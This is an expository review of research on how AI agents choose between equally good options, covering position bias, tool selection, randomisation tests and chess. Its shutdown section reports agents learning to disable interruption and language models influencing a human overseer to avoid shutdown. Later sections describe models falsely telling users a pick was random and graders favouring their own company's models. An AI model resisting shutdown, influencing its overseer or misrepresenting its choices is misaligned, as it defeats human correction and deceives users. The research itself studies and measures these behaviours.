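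The score includes everything that affects the choice, not only value. If two options have the same value under the evaluator's objective and the agent still favours one, the objective may omit something the agent cares about. The agent may also be repeating its last action or favouring a position in the list. Lapses of attention can also skew the split, but only if they favour one option.

A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one using exactly this formula, with $\tau$ as the temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used this to measure attitudes to risk. They asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with one letter. They could read the scores directly for seven models with public weights,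 and they estimated choice probabilities for the other five, mostly from repeated answers.

They showed each pair in both orders to separate value from position. Let $d$ be the part of the score difference that comes from the investments and $p$ the advantage of being listed first. The option listed first leads by $p+d$ in one order and by $p-d$ in the other. Half the difference between these leads is $d$, and half their sum is $p$.

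Buchanan and Foster then fitted a simple formula to the values of $d$, in which an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, is worth

$$V = \mu - r(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

A positive $r$ means that the model dislikes risk. All 12 models had a positive $r$, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. Models at opposite ends of this range would disagree about whether to choose an investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% or one with a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%, because the formula favours the riskier investment only if $r$ is below about 0.006.

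As a check, the researchers trained a small model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. Their method recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046 from pairs the model hadn't seen. The test favoured the method, since they trained the model to follow the same formula they later fitted, but it shows that the method can find a preference when there is one.

The estimates also show why the small-improvement test needs its control. If two investments each return 10% and one is raised to 11%, the fitted formula, with position effects removed, predicts that Gemma 4 chooses the better one 79% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 51% of the time. Llama ranks higher returns above lower ones, but so weakly that a small improvement hardly affects its answers. Without the control, we might conclude that every pair of investments is incomparable for Llama.

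Position mattered most when the two investments were close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often position decided the answer, meaning that one of the seven public models gave the same letter after the investments swapped places. This never happened when one investment was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the formula rated as equal in value, though two such investments can still carry very different risks. These counts contradict the paper's main text, where Buchanan and Foster write that position matters only between identical investments and so has no economic consequence.

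### Separating habits from values

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates language models' values together with several kinds of imperfect choice. The data come from three games in which a language model and a scripted partner manage money and an environmental good for up to five rounds. In each round, the model picks a whole number from 0 to 10, such as an amount to contribute.

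The model of behaviour first scores each action by its consequences for the agent's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment. It does this once with all the remaining rounds in view, giving less weight to later ones, and once for the current round only. In each case, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta q(a) + b R(a)}.$$

Here $q(a)$ is the action's score, $\beta$ is how precisely the agent follows the scores, $R(a)$ is 1 if the agent took the same action in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is how strongly the agent tends to repeat itself. The final probability is a weighted average of the far-sighted and short-sighted versions, plus a small chance of a lapse in which all actions are equally likely.

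If two actions are tied over the whole game, each mechanism has a different effect on the agent's choice between them:

| Mechanism | Can it skew a tie? | Where it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last action | Yes, if the last action was one of the two | First round |
| Looking only at the current round, or discounting | Yes, if one action pays off sooner | Last round |
| Imprecise choice | No | – |
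| Lapses | No, they make the split more even | – |

With $b = 0.85$, for example, an agent choosing between two tied actions repeats its previous choice about 70% of the time, if we ignore lapses and other actions. In the first round it has nothing to repeat, so it would choose each action equally often. A one-round game removes both repetition and short-sightedness, so in this model any remaining skew must come from what the agent values.

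That last step can go wrong because the model has no term for position or for a preference for particular numbers. If an agent favors the number 5 itself, the estimate will count this as a preference for the outcome of contributing 5.

Abels and colleagues tested the approach with three language models and 23 sets of instructions about what to value. Estimating both values and imperfections predicted new choices better than assuming that the models followed their instructions, even when the imperfections were still estimated under that assumption. But the same instruction could yield different estimates in different games. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another, where the players draw on a shared resource. One possible reason is that restraint in the second game can both protect the resource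 and raise the agent's own earnings, so different goals often favour the same action.

The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't uniquely separate values from imperfections. Multiplying all the values by ten and dividing the precision by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so the method fixes the total weight of the values at one. This excludes the zero reward, but some ambiguity remains because an agent that cares about nothing and an agent that cares but chooses with zero precision both pick at random.

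### Ties in reward that differ in safety

When the evaluator knows what people want but has left it out of the reward, the agent's choice between tied actions is the alignment result. The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is an example. The track is a ring of eight squares, and every second square has an arrow. Each step loses the agent one point, and entering an arrow square clockwise earns it three. The designers want the agent to drive round the track.

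An agent doing laps receives rewards of +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. An agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow and back off it gets the same rewards at the same times, so discounting can't separate the two. Both have perfect set accuracy and zero regret, but only the first completes laps. An agent that tosses a coin on each arrow to decide whether to go on or back covers, on average, half the distance of one that keeps going.

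The hidden performance score measures progress round the track, so it distinguishes the two agents, but it doesn't show why they differ. A program that learns by trial and error may settle on stepping back and forth because it found one arrow before the others. An agent that drives full laps may do so for a similarly accidental reason. A small bonus can help explain the behaviour here too. If an agent stops racing when stepping back earns an extra hundredth of a point, it was only picking.

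In another of these gridworlds, the agent can press a button that prevents people from interrupting it. Pressing the button raises the agent's expected reward, so there is no such tie. Leike and colleagues tried two learning programs, and one learned to press the button.

### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing this incentive by training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent up to shutdown. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, so that it does useful work, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

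They define preference purely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always take X, and it has no preference if it would sometimes take X and sometimes Y. By this definition, our agent that picks x 70% of the time has no preference, whereas a random-choice model would score x higher. They use this definition because the problem they want to solve is about behaviour.

The agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories must be incomparability rather than indifference. Suppose the agent picks at random between a short trajectory with one coin and a long one with one coin, and also between the same short trajectory and a long one with two coins. If it were indifferent in both cases, it would also be indifferent between the two long trajectories, but it always chooses two coins over one. Thornley and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, though they trained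 a separate agent for each gridworld, so no single agent showed all of it.

In the main gridworld, the agent has four steps to collect coins, and pressing a button gives it four more. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short run or one worth 3 in the long run. Ordinary training teaches it to press the button every time. The new method makes it repeat the gridworld many times and pays less for a length that it has already used often. The reward for a coin of value $c$ on run $i$ is

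$$\lambda^{N-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, a perfect first run earns 1. On the second run, repeating the same length earns 0.95 and switching earns 1.05. The agent would like to alternate, but it can't remember earlier runs or tell which run it is on. The best it can do is choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

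The researchers measure neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

$$-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l).$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 70/30 split 0.88, a 90/10 split 0.47, and a fixed choice 0. A second score, usefulness, is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks in gridworlds they hadn't trained on, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. The results of both papers were:

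| Agent | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new method | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one gridworld | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Network trained with PPO | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Language model | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The language model's result also works as a rough small-improvement test. The coin in the longer run was worth 1 to 25 more than the coin in the shorter run, but average neutrality was 0.97, so the difference could have had little effect on the choice.

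For the simple agent, part of this insensitivity comes from dividing by $m$, which gives the best result at each length the same reward. In the real world, nobody may know the right number to divide by. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment without the division, varying one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This is still random choice by their definition, although an agent with a score of 0.5 chooses one length 89% of the time.

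### Objections to the neutrality proposal

An agent that picks at random between short and long trajectories might also pick at random between accepting shutdown and resisting it. Thornley and colleagues reply that pressing the button in the gridworld fixes the trajectory's length, whereas an agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down, so resisting only changes the odds. They argue that a neutral agent won't give something up to change those odds, just as someone who is happy to let a coin decide wouldn't pay to bias the coin. Resisting usually uses up something, such as effort that could have gone into the task, so the agent won't resist.

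This reply depends on assumptions about how advanced agents choose under uncertainty, and it gives no protection when an agent loses nothing by resisting. The first test of it was discouraging. Cullen and colleagues gave language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer but would do somewhat worse on the task as a result. Models with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, and models trained for neutrality did so 47% of the time. That is a large reduction, but the theory predicts zero, and 47% is about what the objection predicts.

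*Towards shutdownable agents* reports better results from a later test by the same group. After training, the average probability of paying to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards. The trained models would therefore hardly ever influence shutdown if they always gave their most likely answer, but they would still do so about a quarter of the time if they sampled their answers.

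Training an agent to be reliably neutral may also be as hard as giving it the right goals, in which case neutrality would be no use as a second line of defence. The researchers expect neutrality to be easier to train, because it is a simple condition and anyone can observe how long a trajectory lasted, but they haven't yet compared the two.

Another objection comes from *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), which argues that technical solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance, and that the case for a catastrophic shutdown problem still needs further assumptions and evidence. The usefulness score doesn't show whether overall performance fell, because it compares an agent only with the best result at the length it chose. In the language-model experiment, the model with ordinary training took the more valuable coin in all 1,000 tests. The neutral model took the less valuable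 coin in 564 of them and still scored 1.00. Based on how the researchers drew the coin values, it collected roughly 9% less value than the ordinary model.

Thornley and colleagues accept some loss of this kind, because an agent that always took the longer run for the bigger coin would have the preference they want to avoid. They expect the loss to matter less outside the gridworld, where a neutral agent would work towards its goals as if it could not influence when it shuts down. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by measuring how well such agents achieve their goals when the score no longer depends on the run length they chose.

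## Experiments that make the options equal

When an agent picks one of two equally good options more often than the other, the cause may be a value, a learned association, a position bias or a failure to randomise. Experiments can separate some of these causes. Experimenters usually offer options that are equally good for the task, vary one feature that shouldn't matter, show the options in every order and compare the agent's picks with an even split.

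### Separating position from preference

Suppose a model chooses between two equally good tools, A and B. It picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. An experimenter who always listed A first would report a 90% preference for A. Averaged over both orders, A's share is (90 + 50)/2 = 70%. When A comes second, B comes first and gets the other 50%, so the first position's average share is also (90 + 50)/2 = 70%. The model therefore favours both tool A and the first position.

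Other combinations have other causes:

| A's share when first | A's share when second | A's overall share | First position's share | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% | A and the first position |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | A only |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% | The first position only |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | The first position, every time |

In a random-choice model, each of the two effects in the top row triples the odds of the option it favors. When both favor A, the odds of picking A are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the effects oppose each other, they cancel out and the two options are equally likely.

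In the bottom row, position determines every choice, so the model never randomises, even though A's overall share of 50% looks like a fair coin toss. It might also have a mild preference for A that never affects the outcome.

Five options have 120 possible orders, so experimenters often use only five of them, moving the last option to the top each time. Every option then appears once in every position. But most options keep the same neighbours, so an option that benefits from being next to a weak one will keep that advantage. Random shuffling avoids this problem.

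### Five tools for the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied this design to tools from an online marketplace. They assembled ten groups of five tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests per group that any of the five could answer. Each model received each request five times with the tool list rotated, so it made 500 choices per group.

They measured bias as the total variation distance from an even split. If a model gives tool $i$ a share $P_i$ of its choices, the distance is

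$$\delta = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac15\right|.$$

This is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same tool. The researchers computed it once for tools and once for list positions, then averaged the two:

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
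| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

These figures are too large to be due to chance. If a model picked at random 500 times, its distance from an even split would average only about 0.04.

The combined score is less informative than its two parts. A model that always calls the first tool in the list has a tool bias of 0, a position bias of 0.8 and a combined score of 0.4. A model that always calls the same tool, wherever it appears in the list, also has a combined score of 0.4. A developer can fix the first problem, but not the second, by shuffling the list before every request.

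Position bias tended to be weak in groups where one tool dominated and stronger where no tool stood out. Five of the seven models also tended to favour the same tools, probably because of something they shared in their training or in how they read the tools' descriptions.

### Were the tools really equal?

Blankenstein and colleagues used the tools' descriptions to judge whether they were interchangeable. GPT-4 flagged any tool that couldn't do the same task as the others in its group, and the researchers then inspected the groups by hand. This procedure didn't compare the tools' speed, accuracy or price, so one weather service may have been better than another.

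The tools also looked different to the models, which were given only each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts). A description that closely matches the request is some evidence that the tool will do the job, so an agent that picks the closest match is behaving sensibly, even if the experimenter knows that all five tools would have worked.

The paper calls this match between request and description the strongest driver of the models' choices, but the supporting correlations are modest. The correlation between a tool's selection rate and how closely its function's description matched the requests was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Only these Qwen and Gemini correlations were statistically significant among the 21 tested (seven features on three models), and about one such result would be expected by chance. A regression on all seven features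 explained less than 40% of the variation in selection rates for each model.

Changing the descriptions gives better evidence because it tests cause and effect. When the researchers replaced the description of each group's most popular tool with random text, Gemini's distribution of choices moved by 0.42 on average, using the same kind of distance measure. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved it by 0.34. In one group the swap reversed the two tools' popularity, while in another it had hardly any effect.

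Scrambling every name and description moved Gemini's choices further from an even split. If the match with the request fully explained those choices, the scrambling should have made the split nearly even. Some parameter fields were left intact, so those may have influenced its choices.

Training can also shift a model's preferences. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which shows that exposure alone can change which tool a model picks, even when the tool itself stays the same. The share was still below the 20% that an even split would give, so exposure did not make the tool a favourite.

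The researchers' remedy separates judging which tools are suitable from choosing among them. A second model lists the tools that can handle the request, and a random number generator picks one. This reduced GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias from 0.38 to 0.09. In a separate test with eight tools per request, more than 99% of the tools the second model listed were suitable, but it found all the suitable tools only 69% of the time. Any tool it regularly misses will still be picked too rarely.

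### Changing one field at a time on newer models

The models in *BiasBusters* are now old. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a related experiment on five newer ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The experiment used tools built for five tasks, such as sending an email. The tools in each comparison differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters. This design shows more clearly what the models respond to, but it means the bias scores can't be compared directly with those in *BiasBusters*.

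Parameters had the largest effect. Among the statistically clear results, the typical preferred set of parameters multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 46 after adjusting for position, compared with about 4.4 for the typical preferred server name. When tools differed only in their names, the models often picked the first. In six of Qwen's comparisons, position determined the choices so completely that the researchers could not estimate any other preference.

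Options are hard to make equal because even the name of a field can affect which tool a model picks. Each email tool had a field for the recipient, normally called `to`. When one of two tools called it `recipient_id`, the models picked that tool 1 to 10% of the time. When the field was called `receiver`, they picked the tool 35 to 51% of the time. Both names are less common than `to`, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account number, not an email address. A model that avoids the tool may be making a reasonable guess about which tool will accept the address it has.

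Another test supports this reading. Some requests required sending a copy to a second person, and only one of the tools had a field for that. All five models picked that tool, even when it was listed second. The models were evidently checking whether each tool suited the request. Position had much less influence when a wrong choice would have caused a failure than when little else distinguished the tools.

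### Asking a model to choose at random

An agent that has to pick one of several tools has no instruction to pick evenly. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by asking models to choose at random. In the prompt, a group of friends visiting Los Angeles can't agree on a plan and asks the model to pick between two activities completely at random. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs from a list of 100 legal activities, including hikes, museum visits, hunting trips and political rallies. In separate conversations, they asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100, then measured the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it.

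They ran the test without tools, with a clock that returned the time to a millionth of a second, and with a fair coin:

| Model and reasoning setting | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the maximum reasoning setting but showed bias at a slightly lower one, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

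Position bias doesn't explain the correlations. The pairs were random, so a habit of picking the first activity would favour liked and disliked activities equally. A model without a good source of randomness may also pick unevenly, but that alone doesn't explain why its picks follow its ratings.

A model's preference can affect a choice made with a clock if the model picks the rule after reading the time. A fair method is to decide in advance that an even final digit means the first activity, then read the clock. GPT-5.5 read the clock every time, but often chose the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 did this when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and an evening at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run, it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have picked the nightclub, it used a different rule that also picked the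 mountain. A coin makes this harder because heads conventionally means the first option. With the coin, none of the four correlations differed clearly from zero.

A small bias can produce a high correlation. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so chance alone would move its selection rate by about 3.5 percentage points. If selection rates otherwise followed the ratings perfectly, a typical departure of five points from 50% would produce a correlation of 0.82. Betley and colleagues therefore measure the size of the bias separately. They estimate the share of biased answers as $2(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the model picked the activity it had rated higher. For a model that picks the higher-rated activity 60% of the time, the estimate is 20%.

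### The model's taste or the user's welfare

A model might avoid a hunting trip because it rates hunting poorly, or because it thinks another activity would be safer for the friends. To test this, the researchers asked the models to rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. For GPT-5.5 without tools, these ratings predicted the picks almost as well as the preference ratings did (correlations of 0.80 and 0.82, respectively).

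Because the two sets of ratings were so similar, the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure how well one rating predicts the picks after removing what the other can already explain:

| Model, without tools | Preference | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.14 | 0.35 |

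Preference is the better explanation for Opus 4.7 and Gemini, and welfare is the better one for Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.5, both contribute. The researchers conclude that preference usually fits better but can't rule out welfare.

The preference ratings may also partly reflect concern for the user, because one of the five versions of the question asked how much the model would like *the user* to do the activity. The other four asked about the model's own taste. Recomputing the correlations without that one version would be an easy way to check.

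The friends asked for a random choice and didn't get one, and the model usually told them the choice was random. That is an alignment failure whether the model followed its own taste or its view of their welfare.

### Shuffling labels between answers

Experimenters can use options of unequal quality if they randomly assign the feature under test. Betley and colleagues had one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write four answers to each question, then randomly labeled the answers with the names of four different models. Some answers were surely better than others, but over many questions each name appeared on good and bad answers equally often. A grader that judged only the answers would pick each name 25% of the time.

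The graders were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.4. Both favoured answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. Each also somewhat favoured its own company's models. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex favoured GPT-4o on general chat questions but treated the two names equally on proofs.

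Favouring a capable model's name is a shortcut, since better models usually write better answers. This shortcut could also explain the apparent company loyalty if each grader rated its own company's model as stronger. But when the researchers asked the graders to rate the models' abilities, the ratings didn't match the graders' choices between the two leading names on the chat questions. The shortcut is therefore a less likely explanation, though the evidence is weak for Codex, which showed the loyalty on only one of two sets of questions.

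Hiding the names confirmed that they caused the bias. When instructed to load only the questions and answers, both graders picked all four names about equally often. A vaguer instruction to load only what a fair assessment needed worked for Claude Code but not for Codex.

The same logic applies to hiring tests. Suppose an evaluator has two CVs and two names, one typically male and one typically female. Swapping the names and swapping the order of the CVs gives four versions. Each name appears equally often on each CV and in each position, so differences in CV quality and position bias cancel out, leaving the effect of the name. According to Betley and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that models in realistic hiring tests favoured female and Black candidates, and that the models' written reasoning didn't mention it.

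Such a result shows that the name or group changed the decision, but not why. A model may have learned to associate some names with success, or training against one kind of discrimination may have overcorrected. Either would be a problem for an employer who wants equal treatment.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these experiments, the model's choice has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. It placed the two tasks in random order and estimated the effect of position separately.

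That effect was often very large. On a set of professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1 when the tasks were otherwise equally attractive to it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second of two questions from Quora but towards the first of two professional tasks, so a correction for position measured on one kind of task can't be applied to another. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller position biases on average.

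Position bias can also make a model look inconsistent. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random for each pair, its choices among tasks A, B and C are effectively three coin tosses. A quarter of the time, they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Wang and colleagues report that more capable models had fewer such cycles. When they left out the models with strong position biases, this trend nearly vanished on professional tasks and weakened on the Quora questions.

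Most of the paired tasks differ in many ways, so they aren't ties. The closest to a controlled comparison is a free choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures to Celsius. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words or writing Roman numerals) than when it was creative (writing metaphors, crossword clues or joke acronyms). The creative tasks control for length, because a model that just tended to write less would choose the shorter version of those too.

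Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. But the tedious tasks also have right and wrong answers, while the creative ones mostly don't. A list of 80 conversions has twice as many places to make a mistake as a list of 40, so a preference for avoiding errors would also lead a model to choose the shorter list. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using tedious tasks that can't go wrong, such as copying the same word many times.

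The models also preferred one group of questions to nearly everything else. The researchers had let the models write about any subject, then created questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly all the models chose these over real people's questions. The models may prefer these subjects, or they may just favor text that resembles what they tend to produce.

### When nothing in the question settles the choice

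A model sometimes has to choose for someone whose preferences it only partly knows. Suppose a person ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have a and d or b and c, because the first pair has both the best item and the worst. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave such questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*.

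The correct answer is that the information is insufficient. All four models instead picked the bundle with the best single item at least 80% of the time, regardless of the kind of ranking. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. At most 17% of answers stated this rule as an assumption. Two of the models never answered "insufficient information" at either of two temperatures, so random sampling wasn't the cause.

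This very strong tie-breaking pattern is probably a learned rule rather than a value. Comparing the best items first is a standard way to order bundles, and the models applied it to abstract items that nobody has a reason to like. It still affects the person the model acts for, who may well prefer 20 decent items to one excellent one. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer made the models say so more often, although on a related task Claude then chose it too often.

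Hosseini and colleagues also tested choices among several acceptable solutions. In a matching problem, models pair up two groups of people according to their rankings of each other. One solution may maximise total satisfaction, while another does the most for the worst-off person. When asked only for a matching, the models tended to use the textbook method. When asked to pick their favourite from a list, they often picked a solution that failed to meet the standard their reasoning pointed to. The researchers used language models to identify that standard, so some of these mismatches may be errors of interpretation. But the models also made many mistakes when told which standard to use. A pick that violates a model's apparent standard may therefore reflect poor checking, and gives little evidence of a hidden preference.

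### Which control tests which explanation

Each control removes some explanations and leaves others:

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show every order | Position bias | Why the model favours an option once position is balanced |
| Swap or shuffle one feature between options | Real differences in quality | Whether the feature matters as a value, a shortcut or an association |
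| Provide a coin and fix the rule in advance | Inability to randomise | Whether the model would use the coin unprompted |
| Keep the wording and reverse the consequences | Association with particular words or options | Which consequence matters, and for whose sake |

The two-path test with the useless key lacked a swap. The small-improvement test estimates how much the model would give up for its favourite option, which none of these controls does.

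Reversing the consequences is the most useful control for separating values from associations. Betley and colleagues did this with questions that have a wide range of defensible answers, such as how many spots all living giraffes have in total. In one version, the user mentions a bet that sends a donation to a good cause if the model's estimate is above 30 million and to a bad cause if it is lower. The other version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an estimate that helps the good cause half the time.

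Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. A preference for large numbers can't explain this pattern, because it would raise the rate in one version and lower it in the other. The consequence itself must have affected the estimate.

It's less clear which value caused the bias. The bias was about as strong when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so concern for charity isn't needed to produce it. In another version, the estimate decided whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, and Claude models tended to favour the user. A tendency to please the user may therefore explain part of the result.

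A preference is also more credible if it appears in a different kind of behaviour. In an exploratory experiment, the same researchers told models to send money to various recipients with a payment tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The models made more attempts for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because there were only about 15 recipients, the two lower correlations are weak evidence. But the test avoids position bias, since it has no list of options, and it doesn't require the model to randomise.

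## Records of human chess: how people choose among equally good moves

Equally good moves arise naturally in chess games between people who want to win, whereas experimenters have to work hard to make two options equal. Records of hundreds of millions of these games are public. Programs called engines, which play far better than any human, can value every move in them in hundredths of a pawn. A move valued at 0.25 leaves the player ahead by about a quarter of a pawn.

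Engine values are estimates, and even the best engines can't determine the optimal move in most positions (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*). Rounding also creates ties. According to Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, the engine Stockfish used to round values to steps of 8/197 of a pawn, or about 0.04, during the search itself. Two moves with the same engine value may therefore be only nearly equal.

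Endgames with few pieces are the main exception. A program can start from every possible checkmate, find the positions that lead there by force, and continue backwards until it has computed the result of perfect play from every position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this retrograde analysis. Ties between winning moves in these endgames are therefore exact.

### Matching the first move or any equal move

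Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess International Master, began comparing players' moves with those of chess engines after a cheating accusation at the 2006 world championship match. He recounts in *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026) that he kept a separate tally of positions where several moves tied for best.

*Four Data Science Curveballs* (Regan, 2016) defines two scores. The first measures single-reference accuracy as the share of positions in which the player chose the move the engine listed first. The second is a form of set accuracy because it also accepts any move with the same value as that move.

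The two scores can differ only when moves tie for best, which happens in 8–10% of positions according to Regan. *London Calling* (2018) similarly reports a unique best move in just over 90% of positions. Under an older engine, Rybka 3, moves tied for best in over 13%. If a tenth of positions have two moves tied for best, a perfect player who chooses between them at random matches the first-listed move 95% of the time. This 5% loss is much smaller than the loss on the open grid.

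The engine's settings affect these scores almost as much. Regan found that players at every level scored two to three points higher on both measures when the engine ran in its normal playing mode than when it fully evaluated many moves.

The stricter score is still useful for detecting cheating. Someone who copies an engine will tend to play its top-listed move even when another is just as good, so matching the engine's choice among equally good moves is evidence of copying, though not of skill.

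### Players favour the first of two tied moves

Regan's model uses the engine's move values and the player's skill to predict how likely the player is to choose each move. Like other random-choice models, it originally gave equally valued moves the same probability.

Human players choose unevenly among moves that a chess engine rates as equal, as Regan (2012) reported in *When is a Law "Natural"?*. When Rybka 3 gave two moves the same value and a player chose one of them, it was the first-listed move about 58% of the time. When three moves tied, the split was 44%, 32% and 24%, in listed order. The players never saw the list, because Regan ran the engine on games that were already over.

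The pattern also held for bad moves. Regan looked at positions from tournaments with an average rating of at least 2725 where the third and fourth moves on the list tied at a quarter of a pawn or more below the best. Of the 472 times players chose one of these two moves, they chose the third 284 times (60%). If they favored neither move, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 100,000 samples. When the tied moves were blunders, at least a full pawn worse than the best move, players chose the higher-listed one in 827 of 1,392 cases (59%).

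Regan found about the same share at every rating level and stage of the game. He later joked that players seemed to be passing an "ESP test".

When several moves are equally good, an answer key made from the engine's first-listed moves therefore slightly favours a player who chooses as people usually do over one who chooses at random.

The 2016 slides include results from newer engines, Stockfish and Komodo, and compare exact ties with small differences between the top two moves:

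| Difference in value | Share choosing the higher-listed move |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 57–59% |
| 0.01 | 53–55% |
| 0.02 | 58–59% |
| 0.03 | 60–61% |

Players favoured the first of two tied moves more strongly than they favoured a move that was better by a hundredth of a pawn. Regan asked in 2012 whether masters can detect a difference that small, since they choose the slightly better move more than half the time. The stronger preference between tied moves makes this doubtful, because there is no difference to detect.

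### How the engine's list records its earlier opinions

Regan's explanation starts with how an engine searches. The engine looks a short way ahead, values the moves, sorts them, and then repeats this one step deeper. The sort is stable, so tied moves keep their order, and a lower-ranked move can overtake a higher one only by getting a strictly better value.

Suppose a shallow search scores move A at 0.30 and move B at 0.20, and a deeper search scores both at 0.25. The engine still lists A first because it keeps the earlier order, so the order of tied moves shows which one looked better in a shallower search. If people look only a short way ahead, they will tend to prefer A.

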